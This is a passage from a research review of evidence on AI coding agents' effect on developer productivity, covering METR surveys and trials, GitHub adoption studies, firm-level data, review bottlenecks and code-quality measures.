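- GPT-5 tended to assume that a task had succeeded if the user quit without complaining, and it missed cases where a later session undid or repeated the work.

The researcher had human estimates to compare with GPT-5's for 34 tasks. GPT-5's were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and mostly higher. When several staff members estimated their own daily savings, every estimate was lower than GPT-5's. The human estimates don't establish the true time.

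The time spent is also uncertain. The count includes ten minutes for one short message but nothing for the half hour a developer spends reading code without typing. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, which supplied the definition of time savings, has a similar problem because it can't measure time spent checking outside the conversation.

The person with the highest figure, 11.6x, ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while the others ran between 1.1 and 1.5. He often had more than ten terminal windows open, and some of his agents worked alone for one to three hours. METR's trials assigned one task at a time, so they may have missed gains from this way of working. But running more agents also makes it easier to do work of little value.

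### What surveys add to trials

Surveys can cover work that trials exclude, such as tasks developers withheld from METR's second trial. METR (2026) is optimistic that careful survey questions, combined with studies of how developers spend their time, could produce useful evidence.

Surveys can also suggest the direction of change. Respondents to METR's survey remembered a median value gain of 1.3x for March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026 and expected 2.5x for March 2027. If people overstate their gains by the same factor every year, the real gain also rose by about half between 2025 and 2026.

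This comparison is less reliable because respondents gave all three figures in 2026 and had to recall the one for 2025. Someone convinced that agents have transformed programming may remember AI as less helpful in 2025 than it seemed at the time. But METR notes that 1.3x roughly matches what participants in its first trial believed in early 2025, which suggests that memories had not shifted much. The average respondent had used AI for programming for 19 months but agents for only seven, so many of the 2025 figures probably describe chatbots and autocomplete. The rise is consistent with agents making a difference, but models also improved during that year, and two figures a year apart can't show whether anything changed in November.

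A small experiment that doesn't rely on memory supports the direction of the self-estimates. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight working hours to make a model-training script run faster and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. The pilot covers a single task with an easily measured goal, and it doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

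### How far to discount claims from 2026

METR's early-2025 trial is the only study it knows of that measured both how much developers thought AI changed their working speed and how much it actually did. METR's second trial also recorded developers' forecasts, but tasks withheld from that trial make the measured time savings unreliable. There seems to be no comparable study of 2026 agents.

Correcting the new survey for the error found in the first trial gives very different results depending on the method. In that trial, developers believed that AI had cut a 100-minute job to 80 minutes, when it had actually taken 119. A reported speed gain of 3x means that they believe such a job now takes 33 minutes. If they still underestimate by 39 minutes, it really takes 72, and the gain is 1.4x. If the true time is still about 1.5 times their estimate, it takes 50 minutes, and the gain is 2x. Neither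 calculation applies to the survey's value figures, because the trial measured only time.

The gap between developers' estimates of their productivity and their actual productivity may well have shrunk, because a developer can easily misjudge a difference of 20 percent but is less likely to mistake a two-hour job for a twenty-hour one. It may have grown in other ways, because agents let people do several things at once and take on more optional work, which makes time and value harder to judge.

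Very large productivity claims deserve the most caution. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and individual gains don't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

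For its next survey, METR suggests surveying managers as well and taking AI tools away from some randomly chosen respondents for a month. If those respondents also estimated their gains beforehand, researchers could compare the estimates with the actual gains from current agents.

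## Developers on GitHub before and after adoption

GitHub records what developers produced before and after they adopted an AI tool, so researchers don't have to rely on anyone's memory or estimates. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) applies the same method to these records to compare autocomplete, synchronous agents and asynchronous agents. It covers more than 100,000 developers and follows their work from lines of code to releases. The developers chose when to start using a tool, so the study isn't a randomised trial. The main difficulty is estimating what they would have produced without the tool.

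### Dating adoption and choosing controls

Microsoft, which owns GitHub, gave the researchers internal records of Copilot use. They combined these with public traces to date each developer's adoption:

- For autocomplete, the date is the start of a Copilot subscription in 2022, when Copilot offered nothing else.
- For synchronous agents, it is the first use of Copilot's agent mode or the developer's first commit to a `CLAUDE.md` instruction file.
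- For asynchronous agents, it is the first pull request from Copilot's unattended agent or from Codex.

Most people who adopt an asynchronous agent also use synchronous ones. Demirer and colleagues therefore credit commits inside the agent's own pull requests to the asynchronous agent, and any increase in the developer's other commits to synchronous agents. If an asynchronous agent saves a developer an afternoon and the developer spends it writing more code, that code is counted as an effect of synchronous agents.

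The researchers matched each adopter with a control, a developer who showed no sign of having adopted any of the tools. People tend to adopt tools when they are busy, so the control also had to have a pull request on the same date one year earlier (or in the same week, for some tools). The researchers chose the eligible developer whose number of commits over the preceding 11 weeks was closest to the adopter's.

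They went back a year for two reasons. Many developers who seem not to use AI may use it privately, which would make the effect look too small. People who still avoided AI in 2025 may also have been less active developers in general, which would make the effect look too large.

The researchers divide each developer's weekly output by that developer's own average over the 11 weeks before adoption, then subtract the same ratio for the control. If an adopter goes from 10 commits a week to 22 and the control from 10 to 11, the effect is 2.2 − 1.1 = 1.1, or 110 percent. The main results cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial burst of experimenting has passed.

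The analysis stops at the beginning of February 2026, so only developers who had adopted an agent by about early September 2025 reach week 21. The main results therefore cover fairly early adopters and exclude anyone who started after Opus 4.5 came out in November.

### More commits with each kind of tool

Commits rose by 36 percent with autocomplete. Synchronous agents added another 109 percent of the developer's earlier output, and asynchronous agents added another 34 percent. Summed step by step, these increases give the study's cumulative gains of about 40, 140 and 180 percent.

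The separate estimates are easier to interpret than the 180 percent total, which combines results from different groups of developers. The autocomplete estimate comes from people who subscribed in 2022. The other two come from people who adopted agents in 2025, many of whom probably already used autocomplete or a chatbot. The study didn't follow the same people through all three stages, although MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* presents the cumulative figures as a comparison with developers who didn't use AI.

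To check whether the method finds effects where there should be none, the researchers applied it to two products without AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription) and Docker (which packages a program with everything it needs to run). They dated Docker adoption by the first commit to a configuration file, much as they did for Claude Code. Users of both products had a large burst of activity that mostly faded within about five weeks. By weeks 21 to 30, GitHub Pro had no clear effect on commits, while Docker users' commits were still up 23 percent.

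Docker itself may help developers, so 23 percent is a cautious estimate of how much of the agents' effect comes from people adopting tools when they start something new. Subtracting it leaves a gain of about 86 percent for synchronous agents. In raw numbers, Claude Code users made about four more commits a week than their controls, while Docker users made no more than theirs.

Demirer and colleagues also compare their autocomplete result with the workplace trials of Copilot, in which output rose by 26 percent. Those trials measured output in pull requests, which rose by only 11 percent in the GitHub study. The two results are compatible because the trials had a wide margin of error. The comparison supports the method for autocomplete in 2022, but no comparable trial exists for agents in 2025. Demirer and Musolff also worked on the Copilot trials, so the check isn't fully independent.

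Because the controls come from a year earlier, the estimate also includes the effect of anything else that made developers busier in 2025 but not in 2024, such as a better chatbot, a change at GitHub or a fashion for side projects. Adopters and controls had parallel trends in activity before adoption, but that can't rule out a later change. The Docker comparison helps here too, because the Docker adopters from 2025 also have controls from 2024. But if many of those adopters were also using agents, subtracting their 23 percent removes too much.

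### Whose output rose

The study averages percentage gains across developers, which gives a hobbyist as much weight as a full-time professional. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, their gains of 100 and 10 percent average 55 percent, but their combined output rises 11 percent, from 101 commits to 112. The average describes what adoption did for a typical user but is a poor measure of how much more code the whole group wrote.

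Less active developers gained the most in percentage terms. With synchronous agents, commits rose by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers, who had averaged 0.4 commits a week, and by 62 percent among the most active quarter, who had averaged about 21.

A second calculation gives lower figures for busy developers. The researchers sorted developers into tenths by earlier activity, estimated the number of extra commits in each tenth, and then converted those numbers into percentages. Commits rose by 36, 25 and 12 percent in the three most active tenths. In the top tenth for each measure, lines of code fell by 3 percent and releases by 0.7 percent. The researchers trimmed extreme values before this calculation, which probably affects the busiest developers most, so these figures may be somewhat too low. They are still closer to the modest or negative effects METR measured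 among experienced open-source developers than to a doubling.

An earlier study of Python programmers on GitHub, *Who is using AI to code?* by Daniotti, Neffke and colleagues, found a different pattern. According to a summary on SoylentNews, generative AI had raised productivity by 3.6 percent by the end of 2024, and only experienced programmers benefited. That figure is for programmers in general, while Demirer and colleagues look only at adopters. Experience also differs from recent activity, since an experienced programmer may publish very little on GitHub.

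### Agents against autocomplete, not chatbots

Demirer and colleagues left out chatbots because people use them on many platforms and for many purposes besides code. The gap between 36 and 109 percent is therefore between agents and autocomplete, and the people, years and models also differ.

The study contains some indirect evidence about chatbots. Most developers could use one by 2025, and so could their controls in 2024. The 109 percent is a gain over what developers were already doing, which for many must have included pasting code from ChatGPT. This fits the practical version of the task claim, but it isn't evidence for the strict version, because a developer can double their commits by doing more of the same work.

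### The effect of newer models

After an early dip, the effect of synchronous agents grew again, from 90 percent in weeks 11 to 20 to 109 percent in weeks 21 to 30. Developers may have become better at using the agents, or the agents may have improved. To separate these explanations, the researchers looked only at people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release in February 2025. Because these people all started at about the same time, the researchers could compare the dates of changes in the effect with the dates of Anthropic's releases.

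The adopters' extra commits declined, then levelled off, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, and rose sharply after Opus 4.5 appeared on 24 November. Early users of Copilot's autocomplete in 2022 showed no such rise, and the model behind it hardly changed. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models, rather than practice, were the main cause. They also cite a study of Cursor by Sarkar and Melas-Kyriazi, in which weekly messages to agents rose by 44 percent after the releases of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, mostly for more complex tasks.

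This is some of the best evidence that November 2025 made a difference to ordinary work, because it comes from recorded activity and matches the date that developers name. But there are at most ten weeks of data after the launch, and they include Christmas. Comparing adopters with controls may not remove the holiday's effect, because adopters were spending the holiday on new coding agents and the controls were not. Changes to Claude Code could also have contributed. Copilot's synchronous agent shows no similar recovery, as its effect fell from 51 percent in weeks 11 to 20 to 43 percent in weeks 21 to 30.

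Even if Opus 4.5 caused the whole rise, the trend claim doesn't follow, because steady progress can also change people's habits suddenly.

### From lines of code to releases

The gains are smaller for work that is closer to something people can use. The table gives the change in weeks 21 to 30, with Docker for comparison. The figures for asynchronous agents count only what the agents produced themselves.

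| Measure | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +183% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +68% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +23% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +22% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +4% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | +12% |

Some of the extra lines are probably padding, since agents tend to write longer code than people do. The researchers accept that this inflates the counts of lines and files, but argue that it can't inflate the number of commits, pull requests or releases. They also checked whether developers were just splitting their work into smaller commits, and found that the average commit had not become shorter.

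The evidence for the 20 percent rise in releases is weaker than the evidence for the rise in commits. Docker users' releases rose by 12 percent, and subtracting that leaves a gain of 8 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The rise also varied widely between tools. Releases rose by 29 percent for Claude Code users, by about 1 percent for users of Copilot's synchronous agent, and not at all for Codex users.

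The study's way of counting releases may also exaggerate the gain. For each week, it counts the projects that published a release and that the developer had worked on in the past 12 weeks, even if someone else published the release. A developer who contributes to a quarter more projects will therefore tend to score a quarter higher, even if no project releases more often. Agent users worked on 26 percent more projects, which could account for the entire increase.

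The count may also miss real gains. It leaves out anyone without a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, because a percentage change from zero is undefined, and only 2,800 of about 17,300 Claude Code adopters remain. This excludes people who published their first program with an agent's help, who would be the clearest examples of agents increasing output. A team that publishes once a month may also put twice as many features into each release without changing the count.

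On output, the study shows that counting code greatly overstates the gain in releases. Its results are consistent with a modest increase in releases but don't establish one, and it doesn't directly measure what the releases contain.

### Why more code may not mean more software

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to what economists call weak links, stages that people still do by hand and that limit the gain from speeding up the others. Review is one of them. Of 25,264 agent pull requests from mid-2025, 78.9 percent were each handled by one developer alone, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026). Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) reports that the average time to merge a pull request inside firms grew by 49 percent after agents arrived.

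The study's model treats software production as a chain from lines of code to files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each stage combines the work arriving from the stage before with new effort, such as reviewing. Suppose AI multiplies the arriving work by A while the effort at this stage stays the same. The output of the stage then grows by the factor

G = [θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

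For small changes, 1 percent more arriving work raises the stage's output by θ percent. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily arriving work can replace effort at the stage. If σ is close to zero, the two are needed in fixed proportions, and extra code is useless without extra review. If σ is 1, G equals A^θ and can grow without limit.

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so A^ρ shrinks towards zero as A grows. What remains is a ceiling on the gain:

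(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)).

The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which makes the exponent −1/3. If θ were 0.5, the ceiling would be 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26, so even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 26 percent. They estimate θ at 0.75, which raises that limit to 59 percent. After all five later stages, the maximum increase in releases is about 9 percent.

They chose these two values to fit the autocomplete results, because autocomplete helps only with writing code. The next table shows the measured gains, with the model's predictions in brackets. The predictions assume that each tool affected only the number of lines. Those for Docker are an additional calculation using the same formula and values.

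| Stage | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 51% (54%) | 187% (58%) | 68% (52%) |
| Commits | 36% (30%) | 109% (32%) | 23% (29%) |
| Pull requests | 11% (19%) | 65% (20%) | 22% (19%) |
| Projects | 14% (13%) | 26% (13%) | 4% (13%) |
| Releases | 10% (9%) | 20% (9%) | 12% (9%) |

Synchronous agents do much better than a tool that only writes code would, so Demirer and colleagues infer that agents also help with later stages, for instance by summarising changes for a reviewer. On this view, the bottleneck moves towards release as tools take over more stages, and today's gap between code and releases could narrow.

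The Docker column casts doubt on the estimate of 0.25. Docker doesn't write code, yet its gains shrink in much the same way, and values chosen for autocomplete fit them fairly well. Some of the pattern may therefore come from how the study measures output rather than from a shortage of human effort. For example, how many lines a developer changes varies enormously from week to week, so a quiet period before adoption can make the later increase look huge. The researchers tested a 52-week baseline instead of an 11-week one and found very little bias of this kind, so the cause remains unclear.

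This cannot explain all of the shrinkage for synchronous agents. After subtracting Docker's figures, the gain still falls from 558 percent in lines of code to 86 percent in commits and 8 percent in releases. But the exact elasticity is very uncertain, and Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised and its estimates suggestive. They also assume that people don't move time from writing code to reviewing it. Such a shift would raise the ceiling.

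### More apps, but no more use

A release on GitHub may have no users, so the researchers also counted new products in four online stores. Apple's App Store had 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New apps in the Google Play Store fell over a long period to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000 by mid-2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, though that growth began before coding agents were common. There was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

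These are totals for whole stores, with no control group, so they can't show how many of the new apps exist because of agents. Some may instead meet a new demand for AI products.

Use did not grow with supply. The researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new products received in their first three months. Between 2024 and 2025, the totals were roughly flat for Apple and Google and continued to fall for Chrome. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 percent.

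Demirer and colleagues conclude that the additional apps mostly fail to reach users, either because they are worse or because people have limited attention for new apps. Users may still be finding apps that suit them better. Demirer and colleagues think the rising share of unnoticed apps rules this out, but the number of noticed apps can grow even as their share falls. If new Apple apps doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 percent, the number with that many ratings would rise from 8,400 to 11,200. Users would then have a third more of these apps to choose from, even if total use stayed the same.

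Ratings and downloads are also rough measures of value, and three months is a short time for an app to find its users. The app stores also leave out software that companies build for themselves and small programs that people write for their own use, such as a script that saves an accountant an hour a week.

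## Firms and software projects after adoption

Company records fill part of this gap, because many firms track the features they finish as well as the code they write. These records also show the extra work an agent creates for the user's colleagues, which the user's own record leaves out.

### Comparing early and late adopters

Researchers usually analyse such records with staggered difference-in-differences. Suppose firm A adopts agents in March, and its monthly pull requests rise from 100 to 130 by June. Firm B doesn't adopt until September, and its pull requests rise from 100 to 110 over the same months. The estimated effect of the agents is A's rise minus B's, or 20 pull requests a month. "Staggered" means that firms adopt at different times, so a firm that hasn't adopted yet can serve as a comparison for one that has.

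The subtraction removes anything that affects all firms alike, such as a busy season. It assumes that A would have grown as much as B if A had not adopted agents (the "parallel trends" assumption). As in the GitHub study, similar trends before adoption make this more plausible but can't prove it.

Using A as a comparison after it has adopted can also distort the result. If B gains 20 pull requests when it adopts in September, but A's gain grows by another 10 over the same period, B appears to gain only 10. Newer versions of the method therefore compare adopters only with firms that haven't adopted yet, but few of those remain once nearly everyone has adopted.

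### More code at 718 firms

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) applied this method to about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, the researchers dated each firm's adoption from usage records and GitHub activity. They argue that the timing is close to accidental, because security checks, legal approval and pilots take longer at some firms than at others. That is plausible, though a firm that expects to grow may also speed up approval.

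| Change after adoption | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Finished work | no significant change | no significant change |

Chen and Stratton measured finished work in Jira, a program in which teams list their tasks. A team resolves a Jira "issue" once the code for it is in use, and an "epic" once a whole feature or project is complete. Both counts rose slightly, but the increases could be due to chance. For agents, the estimates rule out an increase in finished work of more than 12 percent. Finished work therefore grew less than code did, but it may still have risen by 5 or 10 percent.

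Teams could also have put more work into each issue, which would not change the count. To check this, the researchers used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time. The prediction may not reflect more thorough work on the same kind of issue, and neither measure includes work that nobody enters in Jira.

These figures average over everyone at a firm, including people who never use the tool. A 20 percent rise in a firm's commits could mean that 40 percent of its developers commit 50 percent more. Firms don't seem to have used the time saved to cut many jobs. The estimates for agents rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in total employment, though the fall for engineers alone could be as large as 13.8 percent.

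Chen and Stratton's "assistants" include both chat windows and suggestions in the editor, so their study comes closer to comparing agents with chatbots than the GitHub study does. Agents raised the three measures of code two to five times as much as assistants did. The difference is large, but firms adopted agents later, when the models were better. It also lends little support to the output claim, because neither kind of tool detectably raised the amount of finished work.

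It also gives little support to the claim that agents let teams attempt much bigger jobs. If they did, the average issue might have grown, although a team can always split a big job into issues of the usual size. The study also provides little evidence about any change in November 2025. Infobae reports that 95 percent of the firms had adopted agents by March 2026, so few non-adopters were left for comparison in the months after Opus 4.5.

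### Longer waits for review

Code review may explain why the extra code didn't become extra features. After firms adopted agents, the average time to merge a pull request rose by 49 percent, from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The share of pull requests on which reviewers asked for changes nearly doubled, and the number of comments per pull request rose by 35 percent. The share of employees who reviewed code grew by 14 percent.

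The average number of pull requests waiting at any time equals the number arriving per day times the average wait in days. With 23 percent more arriving and each waiting 49 percent longer, a firm would have about 83 percent more waiting at once. Developers would then have to keep track of more unfinished changes, some of which may conflict.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

At one company, output measured by pull requests rose much more. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April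 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

How much of this came from AI depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | Change in pull requests |
|---|---|
| Average developer, early 2025 to April 2026 | +109% |
| Each developer before and after first using AI | +42% |
| The same, compared with colleagues in the same month | +22% |
| Compared only with colleagues who had not yet started | +14% or +18%, neither significant |

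The estimates in the last three rows average over early and late months of use, but the gain seems to grow with use. In He and colleagues' preferred model, pull requests rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and were 46 percent higher at the level of use reached by April 2026. Some of that growth may reflect who used the tools most, because productive developers also accumulate more AI-written code. The researchers are more confident that AI raised the number of pull requests than about the size of the increase.

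The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers did not meet the company's target for pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests. The researchers estimate that AI use raised the number of new features per developer to 2.1 times its earlier level and the number of bug fixes per developer to 2.6 times. These categories come mostly from pull request titles. Without records of the company's issues, nobody can tell whether the additional fixes repaired old bugs or bugs that agents had just introduced.

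Adoption raised pull requests by 44 percent in codebases started since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, where the rise could be due to chance. This fits METR's early-2025 trial, in which AI slowed developers on mature projects.

The share of pull requests the company labelled as AI-written rose fastest after the release of Opus 4.5. To find out whether new models had raised productivity, the researchers tested a false release date in August 2025, when no new model came out. The false date appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The data therefore can't show that Opus 4.5, or any other model, caused the productivity gain.

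Reviewers couldn't keep up. The company's total number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each had about twice as many to handle. The company responded mainly by automating:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Review with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

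Code quality did not fall sharply by the study's measures. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat. The ratio of bug fixes to new features that developers opened was no higher after an AI-written pull request than after other pull requests. The researchers also call the merge rate flat, but it fell from 91 to 85 percent, so the unmerged share rose from 9 to 15 percent. None of these measures would reveal undiscovered bugs or code that will be hard to change later.

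The company study and Chen and Stratton's agree more than their headline results suggest. Pull requests rose in both, though the company study didn't measure anything like resolved issues, so it can't show whether features kept pace. Its estimate from comparisons within the same month is 22 percent, almost the same as Chen and Stratton's 23 percent. The company study's larger figures come from an unusually favourable firm after months of heavy use, and they count everything that changed there over the period. The company also let much of its code bypass human review, while AI took part in reviewing only 10.8 percent of pull requests at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, according to Infobae.

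### When Cursor made its agent the default

Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied what happened when Cursor, which already offered autocomplete and chat, made its agent the default mode in early 2025. According to Cursor, which publicised the study, companies merged 39 percent more pull requests afterwards. Cursor chose the date, so the timing did not depend on any company's own projects, as it often does when firms decide for themselves when to adopt a tool.

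This is probably the closest comparison in real firms between an agent and the tools that came before it. It is imperfect because users could switch the agent on some months before it became the default, and the models were improving too. Merged pull requests are also a weak measure of finished features. Some people used the agent only as they would a chatbot. LeadDev reports that users asked it to write code in nearly two thirds of first messages, while in others they asked it to explain an error, interpret existing code or draw up a plan.

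### Speed and code quality in open-source projects

Researchers can inspect the code of open-source projects. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar ones that didn't. The researchers dated adoption by a project's first Cursor instruction file, and most adoptions fell between August 2024 and March 2025. Agarwal and colleagues used much the same method for a range of agents, with data up to November 2025. They separated 401 projects with no sign of an AI code editor from 117 that had used one before their first pull request by an agent.

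Both studies measured quality with SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely bugs and security problems and scores how hard the code is to follow. The table shows average changes after adoption, and "n.s." means a change is not statistically significant.

| Measure | Cursor adopted | Agent as first AI tool | Agent after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3% (n.s.) | +36% | +3% (n.s.) |
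| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6% (n.s.) |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% | +19% (n.s.) |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

The gain in speed from Cursor was brief. Commits rose by 55 percent in the first month and 14 percent in the second, then returned to about their usual level, while the added warnings and complexity remained. In estimates by He and colleagues, messier code slows later work, but complexity would have to triple to cancel the whole gain. They think many developers stopped using Cursor. The gain persisted in months when developers edited Cursor's instruction file, but anyone editing that file is already working on the project, so more commits would be expected in those months anyway.

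Agarwal and colleagues found that agents added almost nothing in projects that already used AI. This is weak evidence against a new stage, because the earlier tools included Cursor and other editors with their own agents, so some of these projects may have been switching from one agent to another. The group was also small. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in its commits, calculated from the published standard error, runs from a 14 percent fall to a 23 percent rise, which includes the 20 percent rise that Chen and Stratton found at firms.

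The quality measures, warnings and complexity, are totals for the whole codebase, so they rise as a project grows even if the new code is as good as the old. In the Cursor study, codebase growth accounted for the extra warnings. Complexity was still 9 percent higher than in projects that grew at the same rate without Cursor, which is a real decline in quality but much smaller than the unadjusted 42 percent.

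Complexity also rose by 43 percent in the projects that had used an AI editor before adopting an agent, although they didn't add more lines of code than their comparison projects. This rise is less worrying because complexity was already unusually high two months before they adopted the agent. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that such early differences weaken their design.

### Too few reviewers or worse drafts

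Slow review may be a temporary problem. Firms built their review processes for the amount of code that people write, and they can hire reviewers or automate more of the checking. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* reports that a senior engineer told Chen and Stratton in an interview that there is only ever one bottleneck at a time, and faster coding moves it elsewhere. Firms have room to automate more, since AI wrote only 23 percent of review comments at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, even though 80 percent of those firms used some form of AI review.

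But agents' drafts may also be worse than people's, in which case extra reviewers would mostly find extra faults. The best evidence is that the share of pull requests sent back nearly doubled, because a longer queue alone doesn't give reviewers more to object to. Larger pull requests can't explain much of the increase either, since with 30 percent more lines in 23 percent more pull requests, each would be only about 6 percent longer on average. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

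The increase in comments is weaker evidence. If the 35 percent includes comments by AI reviewers, and these are 23 percent of the new total, human comments per pull request rose by only about 4 percent. Reviewers may also send more pull requests back because they distrust agents, or because authors now submit drafts they used to correct first. In that case, an agent's first draft could be as good as a person's and still look worse to reviewers, who are used to seeing corrected drafts.

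In the company study, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. A general shortage of reviewers should delay both kinds equally, so the AI-written changes were probably harder to review. But they needed no more rounds of review and were just as likely to be merged, which doesn't suggest that they contained more faults. The labelled pull requests may also have involved different kinds of work.

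A lack of objections can mean that nobody looked closely. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public codebases from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no signs of AI, and the rate for those that did was typically 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap, so it may depend more on who submits the code than on whether AI wrote it.

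Both explanations can be true at once. Suppose reviewers used to send back 15 percent of submissions, including resubmissions, and now send back 30 percent. The average number of reviews per merged pull request then rises 21 percent, from 1.18 to 1.43. If there are also 23 percent more pull requests, total reviews rise 49 percent, with volume and rework contributing about equally. If the share sent back had instead doubled from 5 to 10 percent, rework would have raised reviews per merged pull request by only 6 percent, so the effect of a doubling depends heavily on the starting rate.

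To tell whether the drafts or a shortage of reviewers is the problem, researchers could have agents and people resolve the same issues, then ask reviewers to judge the results without knowing who wrote them. METR's study with maintainers hid authorship this way, but its models predate Opus 4.5. Companies could also give extra reviewers to some randomly chosen teams. If those teams finished more features, a shortage of reviewers was holding them back. If they sent back just as many drafts and finished no more features, the drafts would more likely be the problem.

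Existing records could also help if they showed how long each pull request waited, how long someone spent reading it, and which lines caused later bugs. If pull requests were sent back because the drafts were poor, the share sent back should fall as models improve. This comparison only works if the review rules stay the same, because the share would also fall if a firm stopped reviewing code.
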